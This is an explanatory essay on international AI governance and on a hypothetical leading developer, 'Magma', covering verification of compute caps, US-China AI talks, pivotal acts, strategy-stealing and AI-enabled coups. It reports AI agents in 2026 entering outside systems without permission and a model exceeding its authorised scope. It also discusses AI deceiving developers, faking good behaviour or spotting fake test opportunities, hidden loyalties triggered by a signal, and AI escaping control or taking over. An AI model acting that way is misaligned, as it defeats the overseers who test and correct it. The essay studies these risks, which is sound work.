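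Developers can also get round a cap on single training runs by stopping just below it and calling further work on the same model a new run. Inspectors would therefore have to count all the computation that went into the model and its predecessors. They would also have to monitor post-training, the source of GLM-5.3's gains. Some dangerous systems don't need much computation. For example, the protein-design tools that got past DNA screening are much smaller than the leading language models.

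Governments could also restrict research into more efficient training, as MIRI proposed in a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would also ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach that limit, which leaves a large margin for more efficient methods. But such a low registration threshold would bring thousands of small clusters under international supervision, and governments would have to police research as well as hardware.

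### Does the checking have to be perfect?

Sceptics have a strong case when cheating is quick and a single breach is enough to win. Suppose spies and whistleblowers together have a 20% chance each month of exposing the hidden site with 10,000 chips. If the site needs nine and a half months to break the cap, the chance of exposing it in time is about 88%. If governments have cut the cap to a ninth of its original level because methods have improved, the site needs only a month and the chance falls to about 20%. So a government might cheat because it expects to succeed, or because it fears that its rival will.

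Partial checking can still be worthwhile, because governments consider what they would lose if they were caught cheating, as well as their chance of getting away with it. Several weak checks are also more effective together. If six independent methods each have a 40% chance of detecting a breach, their combined chance is about 95%. An undeclared site would escape the three methods that depend on the chips or on devices attached to them, but the three that rely on people would still have a 78% chance of detecting it.

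Those three methods may not be independent, because a government that can frighten one employee into silence can do the same to the others. Even so, a secret project that has to hide its chips, keep its best researchers quiet and avoid suspicious purchases will usually work more slowly than an open one. An agreement that slows a secret project by a year gives Magma another year to get software patched and respirators stockpiled.

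Checks need to be stricter when cheating could do more harm. An agreement to delay the spread of hacking ability can have fairly loose checks, because people can recover from some cheating. Checks must be much tighter if one secret project could cause a permanent catastrophe. Governments can also start with rules that are easier to check, such as requiring notice of very large training runs, and add stricter ones as verification tools improve.

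### What could Magma add?

Magma could let engineers test monitoring devices in its data centres and pay outside teams to try to defeat the devices. It should publish the designs, because the Chinese government has good reason to distrust a device from an American AI company that it can't inspect. If Chinese engineers can build their own version and look for flaws in Magma's, they are more likely to accept the result.

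Evidence of danger is harder to share safely. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems may one day look less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". A foreign general might read this as a reason to acquire such systems. Records of a model deceiving its developers make a better warning, since no government wants a weapon that disobeys it. Foreign scientists should be able to repeat the tests on their own models.

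Magma could also share benefits with countries that join, such as cheap access to its models for medical research or part of its profits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries that give up the bomb keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Providing access through Magma's servers would be safer than handing over model weights, and Magma could withdraw that access from a country that cheated. But governments may doubt that Magma will keep sharing once it no longer needs their cooperation, so some benefits should arrive early. Export controls may also prevent Magma from offering these benefits without Washington's permission.

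A government can't keep a promise about AI unless it can control its own developers. Amodei wants a law that would require outside tests and let the government block dangerous models. With that law, the United States could promise another country that no American company will release an untested model.

### A halt, or a deal before deployment?

MIRI wants governments to develop the ability to halt frontier AI development worldwide, and eventually to use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from its technical governance team, calls the laws, institutions and technology needed for a halt an "Off Switch". The halt would last until researchers could justify resuming, which might take decades. The team compares this plan with a US government project to dominate AI, light regulation of private companies, and mutual threats of sabotage.

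| Plan | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" here means the world gets stuck with bad values or a bad government, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are the team's own judgements, and they favour the halt partly because they describe a halt that works. If one country cheated, it might be the only one still advancing. The team concedes that a halt would be hard to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. Building the Off Switch is easier to defend, because even someone who opposes a halt today may want the option later.

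Magma may not want a halt if its systems are safe, because a halt would prevent it from improving the systems it uses to protect people. A narrower option is an agreement before deployment. Suppose a rival government is convinced that Magma will have decisive AI within two years. It can accept this, try to stop Magma by force, or negotiate.

Governments sometimes accept a rival's gain, as the United States did when it didn't attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb. But great powers are rarely comfortable relying on a rival's goodwill, and attempts to stop a project tend to escalate. Iran's opponents went from sanctions to sabotage and, in 2025, to air strikes. A negotiated agreement looks less bad for both sides than a war or an AI deployment that terrifies the other side.

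Such an agreement would need to say how Magma must demonstrate that its system is safe, and what it may then use the system for. Medical research and clean energy would be easy to agree on. Basic physics would be harder, because it can lead to new weapons, and even a system for deflecting asteroids might have military uses. The two governments could require notice before any large training run, or fit the chips with a lock that opens only with permission from both countries. They could also build the system in a shared laboratory, as European countries do for particle physics at CERN.

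A deal would let people benefit from a safe system, which a halt would not. But it is harder to check, because inspectors would have to judge whether the system is safe and what its owner is really using it for, as well as count operations, which is mostly what enforcing a halt involves. The argument for a deal also depends on the rival knowing how close Magma is and on the governments having time to negotiate. If Magma can't prove that its system is safe, its rival has little reason to prefer a deal to a halt.

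### How far have the United States and China got?

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that after President Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

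Fujimoto and Benz would class such a channel as a confidence-building measure, which reduces risk through openness instead of limits. It could be very useful. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington could use it to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered the attack. But the channel wouldn't require either government to let inspectors in or train smaller models.

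ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted the next round to go a little further and expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Agreeing on those requirements would be a step towards a deal before deployment.

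When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed a person must be involved in launching any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or what counts as a major operation, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

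The two governments also disagree about international rules. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected.

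The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave 27 November as the date of the next US-China AI dialogue. By early December, there seemed to be no public confirmation that it had happened, so the governments may have met quietly, postponed the meeting or dropped it. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

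## Can the leader be trusted with the power that protection requires?

A government deciding whether to make a deal with Magma would ask whether its AI is safe and what Magma plans to do with it, and everyone else has reason to ask too. To protect people, Magma needs models that can break into networks, watch for dangerous projects and help governments enforce rules. The same models could do great harm if they escaped Magma's control or if someone used them to take power.

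### The developer's own word

Almost any developer can sincerely believe it is the most careful one. Its staff see their own precautions every day but hear about a rival's mainly when those precautions fail. Many of the staff joined because they thought the company was responsible, and they would lose money and influence if they decided it should stop.

A developer can evidently work hard on safety and still be wrong about what its agents will do. In 2026, agents from leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, entered outside organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI also shelved a planned model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These cases don't prove that the companies are less careful than their rivals, because a developer that tests and publishes less would have fewer known problems. The shelved model counts slightly in OpenAI's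 favour, since the company found the problem and gave up a release.

The developer that works hardest on safety may not build the safest AI, as the AI forecaster Eli Lifland and a co-author argued in a response to Karnofsky's essay about Magma. Developers have to choose research methods before they know which ones work, so safety depends partly on luck. Suppose Magma starts with a 10% chance of making its system safe, and a less thorough rival has a 4% chance. If Magma's tests go badly, it may lower its own estimate below 4%, and should then prefer the rival to go first. In a simple model where the rival puts in three-quarters as much effort, Magma ends up preferring the rival's system about 30% of the time.

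Lifland and his co-author suggested that cautious companies agree in advance to deploy the safest system, whoever built it. Magma would find this hard, because deploying first brings prestige as well as money.

### What outsiders can check

Outside testers could give Magma's system thousands of tasks and count how often it breaks the rules. If it breaks none in 1,000 independent tests, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time on tasks like those. But if customers give it a million tasks a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures daily. Testers need much larger samples to rule out rare failures, and even a large sample leaves out tasks that nobody thought to include.

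Embedded evaluators can also check whether the company kept its monitoring on during training, acted on earlier warnings and reported all its incidents. Before anyone tests a new model, Magma could publish predictions of how the model will behave. If these predictions keep coming true, Magma probably understands its models better than a company that explains each surprise afterwards.

Karnofsky proposed a more direct test, in which auditors offer a system a fake opportunity to seize control of a simulated environment. A system that takes it is clearly unsafe, but one that doesn't may either be safe or have realised that the opportunity was fake.

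Magma might also point out that it penalises deception heavily during training. Karnofsky thought that even a small chance of being caught could make deception much less rewarding for an AI system. Lifland and his co-author were not convinced, because supervisors may not know how much deception they miss. If they think they catch half of all deceptive answers but catch only 5%, they will set the penalty far too low. If they raise it, they must almost never punish an honest answer by mistake, or the system will learn to do nothing useful.

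Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, describes a more basic limit in *AGI Ruin* (2022). People can learn from a system's mistakes only if they survive them. A developer therefore has to test systems too weak to kill everyone and hope the results still apply to stronger ones. Some problems may appear only in the stronger systems. For example, a system won't fake good behaviour until it is capable enough to think of doing so. Researchers can try to provoke such problems early, but they have to guess which ones to look for, and their fixes have to keep working in more capable systems.

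How much this matters depends on what Magma wants its AI to do. If a model looks for flaws in Firefox and a person reviews each patch, Magma can probably survive a mistake and learn from it, so ordinary tests are useful evidence. They are much weaker evidence about a system meant to shut down every other AI project in the world.

### One optimist is enough

Suppose five developers could each release an AI program that disables any computer it suspects of running dangerous AI. Suppose also that this would in fact do more harm than good, and that each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them releases the program is

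1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

With ten developers, it is 65%. None of them has to be reckless or badly informed, because whichever developer is most over-optimistic effectively makes the decision. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

The developers could avoid most of the danger by agreeing that nobody will release the program unless at least three of the five are in favour. The chance of a mistaken release then falls below 1%. If the program would do more good than harm, and each developer has a 90% chance of seeing this, a majority will approve it about 99% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would block it about 41% of the time.

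The calculation assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. But developers use similar tests, hire from the same small group of researchers and all profit from optimism about AI, so they may all make the same mistake. A vote is a better safeguard if it includes people with different interests, such as outside scientists and representatives of the countries whose computers the program would disable.

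### Does the leader need a "pivotal act"?

Yudkowsky thinks a safe leader would have to take a step at least as drastic as this. He calls it a pivotal act, meaning one very large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate doing this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of how much power the leader would need.

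Yudkowsky's argument starts from the spread of AI. He expects that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and weaker developers will follow. If all the large developers hold back, that only delays the danger, unless progress in both chips and software stops everywhere. Building an AI that is safe because it is weak doesn't help either, because others can still build a stronger one. His example is using AI to improve public debate on Twitter, which he thinks would be nice but wouldn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

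Yudkowsky sees no reason why there should be a milder act that would stop everyone, although people have looked for one. The other developers are about as capable as the people who want to stop them, so stopping them requires abilities that people don't have. An AI with those abilities would be very dangerous if its design failed, and the leader would have to get the design right the first time. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core that melts down unless its operators actively maintain the right conditions.

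Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agreed that AI could cause human extinction and that some other project would probably build an unsafe system if the world let it. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he denied that the leader must therefore shut the others down by force. He argued that long before the leader could do that, it would have other surprising abilities to show to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate all AI projects.

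Critch also thought that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company planning one has to hire people willing to attack other companies, and such people are hard to manage and may not trust each other. As staff leave, rivals hear about the plan, fear for their own safety and race to get the power first. If the company does get the power, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

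Critch still wanted humanity to be able to destroy dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want AI companies to plan for this. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he suggested that many institutions share the work. For example, states and companies could together make the internet much more secure and build a network of devices that disable rogue AI systems with an electromagnetic pulse. One company might design the devices, and each state might install them on its own territory. This would change the world gradually and alarm fewer people. Critch claimed that this was safer and more practical than leaving everything to one laboratory, but he did not claim that it would succeed.

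Yudkowsky replied in a comment that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He asked who would control the force this required and how anyone could be sure those people would stay friendly. Other readers argued that a capable AI could probably hack the software meant to detect rogue AI, because that software would have to process complicated data and accept frequent updates. They also noted that a false alarm could lead to an attack on a computer in China or Russia.

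Critch's case is weakest where it depends on persuading institutions. One reader of his first essay thought that people favour a pivotal act because they doubt that evidence will move the United Nations or any similar body, not because they are making an error of logic. To them, "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Events in 2026 gave Critch some support, since frightening demonstrations were followed by promises of outside evaluation and a US-China channel for AI incidents. But most of these measures are voluntary, and none would stop a determined project.

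Yudkowsky's argument also has a weak point, since people may be able to live with other projects without stopping all of them. Another reader asked Critch why a safe leader couldn't protect people through direct defence, deterrence and coordination, while its commercial and research advantages helped it grow peacefully. The reader later acknowledged that a cautious leader spends time and money on safety, so less cautious projects might overtake it.

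Much of the disagreement is about how much damage one unsafe system can do in a world that also has safe ones. Yudkowsky imagines a system that designs self-replicating microscopic machines and uses them to kill everyone at the same moment. If that is possible, patched software and stockpiled masks won't save anyone. But if an unsafe system has to gain power gradually, by hacking, trading and persuading people, safe systems can oppose it at every stage, and many weak measures may together be enough.

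### Can safe AI copy what unsafe AI does?

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines a reason for optimism about that gradual contest. Suppose unsafe AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with safe AI control the other 99%. We can treat these people as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unsafe AI. If the unsafe AI finds a good way to gain influence, each group can have its own AI do the same. All 100 players should then do equally well on average, so people should keep about 99% of the influence.

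The strategy-stealing assumption is that people can always copy in this way. It holds if, for any strategy an unsafe AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people with similar resources has one that works about as well. The name comes from a game theory proof in which the first player "steals" the second player's winning strategy.

The argument works best if the total amount of influence is fixed, so that one side's loss is always another's gain. It can fail if both sides can lose. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* gives an example with two players, A and B. Each values its own victory at 3 and a disaster that ruins both at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0, the same as the disaster.

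A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing the disaster. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. On its turn, B expects 1.8 from pressing and 1.5 from passing, so it presses. Knowing this, A can work out what each of its own options is worth:

| A's choice | What follows | Value to A |
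|---|---|---|
| Press | 60% chance that A wins | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses, with a 60% chance of winning | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 |

So A surrenders, although it moves first and has the same button as B. It could copy B's strategy, but it would rather lose than risk ruining everything. A would fight only if it had a better than two-in-three chance of winning.

If B were an AI that would kill everyone, A would value B's victory at 0 and gain nothing by surrendering. A's best choice would be to press the button, despite a 40% chance of disaster. In the other case, A loses the contest because it is cautious.

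Easy destruction is the exception that matters most for Magma. If an unsafe AI with 1% of the resources can release a deadly virus, the other 99 groups could release viruses too, but that would only kill more people. They need a defence, which may take far more resources than the attack. People also need food and clean air, while an AI may need only electricity and working machines, so it can accept damage that people can't.

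An unsafe AI could also demand resources by threatening destruction. The reader who asked Critch about resilience gave several reasons why this might fail. Safe AI systems could commit in advance to refusing or retaliating, and a capable system already committed to never giving in would be a poor target for blackmail. People might also detect the plan. These are good reasons to refuse, but they offer less protection against an attacker that doesn't mind losing, because it may carry out the threat anyway.

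People may also fail to use their resources well. Wei Dai objected that a safe AI that respects its owner's wishes may also go along with the owner's mistakes, and that people may be unable to supervise a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that an owner can ask for influence to use later without specifying how the AI should get it. But he agreed that people might not care enough about the distant future, or might hand their resources to an unsafe AI because they thought it was a good idea at the time.

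Under Christiano's argument, many cautious developers and governments could control the safe 99% between them, instead of one company controlling it all. This would make it harder for them to act quickly together, but also harder for any one of them to take over.

### How protection could become a coup

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could remove one of the main obstacles to seizing power. In the past, a would-be dictator needed help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot. If, for example, each person involved had a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot of 1,000 people would have almost no chance of staying secret, but a plot of ten would have about a 90% chance. If AI systems could do the work of the other 990, the plotters would no longer need those people's consent.

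One danger is that a head of state or company executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could also secretly train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI abilities, such as hacking and weapons design, for itself.

Magma's work on protection could contribute to all of these. While Magma searches the world's software for flaws, it could keep a few of the most useful ones secret. A government could take a system that monitors computers for dangerous AI and use it to watch journalists and opposition politicians. If Magma supplied AI for a country's military drones, whoever controlled the drones' instructions could use force without persuading any soldiers. Those drones might spread because people feared a less cautious project, and a leader who wanted power could exaggerate the danger.

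Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules that make AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including the developer's own executives and the head of state. Outside auditors would check models for secret loyalties, and strong internal security would stop a few employees from altering a model unnoticed. Several institutions would have access to the most powerful AI capabilities, so a legislature, for example, could use AI as capable as the president's to examine what the government was doing. Armed forces would avoid relying on a single developer.

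These safeguards have gaps. A rule that an AI must refuse illegal orders may be unclear when a president claims emergency powers and the courts have not yet ruled. Auditors could miss a secret loyalty that affects the AI's behaviour only after a particular signal. Wider access also makes theft and misuse more likely, the problem Anthropic faced when it expanded access to Mythos. Magma could reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own secure servers, letting several institutions use the model there, and requiring approval from two of them for the most dangerous uses. Magma should accept such limits before it is far ahead, because afterwards there may be nobody who can enforce them.

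A coup attempt, whether or not it succeeds, could also make loss of control of AI more likely. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. Safeguards against a coup therefore also give some protection against unsafe AI, because they keep more people in a position to notice a problem and refuse to cooperate.

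### What were Magma's chances?

Lifland and his co-author also estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future. They made these judgements soon after Karnofsky published his essays in 2022. Both assumed that Magma was fairly careful and had a lead of at least six months.

| Forecaster | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Range |
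|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 25% | 10–50% |
| His co-author | 56% | 42–78% |

The ranges show where each of them thought their estimate might end up after a few more months of full-time work, so the ranges don't cover every way both could be wrong.

The co-author gave a 10% to 60% chance that AI would follow its developer's intentions without months of extra safety work. If it didn't, success depended mainly on whether Magma had useful AI assistants, which the co-author considered as likely as not. Magma had a 50% to 90% chance of fixing the problem with these assistants, compared with 10% without them. The midpoints of these ranges give an overall chance of success of about 61%, close to the 56% from a simulation.

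Lifland was more pessimistic partly because he thought attackers probably had the advantage. He thought Magma could extend the period of low risk by a few years at most. He also thought success depended more on how hard the safety problem turned out to be than on how many people worked on it. He estimated that if half the talent working on AI risk disappeared, Magma's chance of success would fall only from 25% to roughly 24%.

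These estimates include the chance that Magma fails to make its own AI safe, so they don't measure how well a safe leader could protect the world. They also predate the laboratory incidents and pauses of 2026. For simplicity, the co-author assumed that success only required an AI that did what its developer intended, so an AI that faithfully helped Magma's chief executive become a dictator would have counted as a success.
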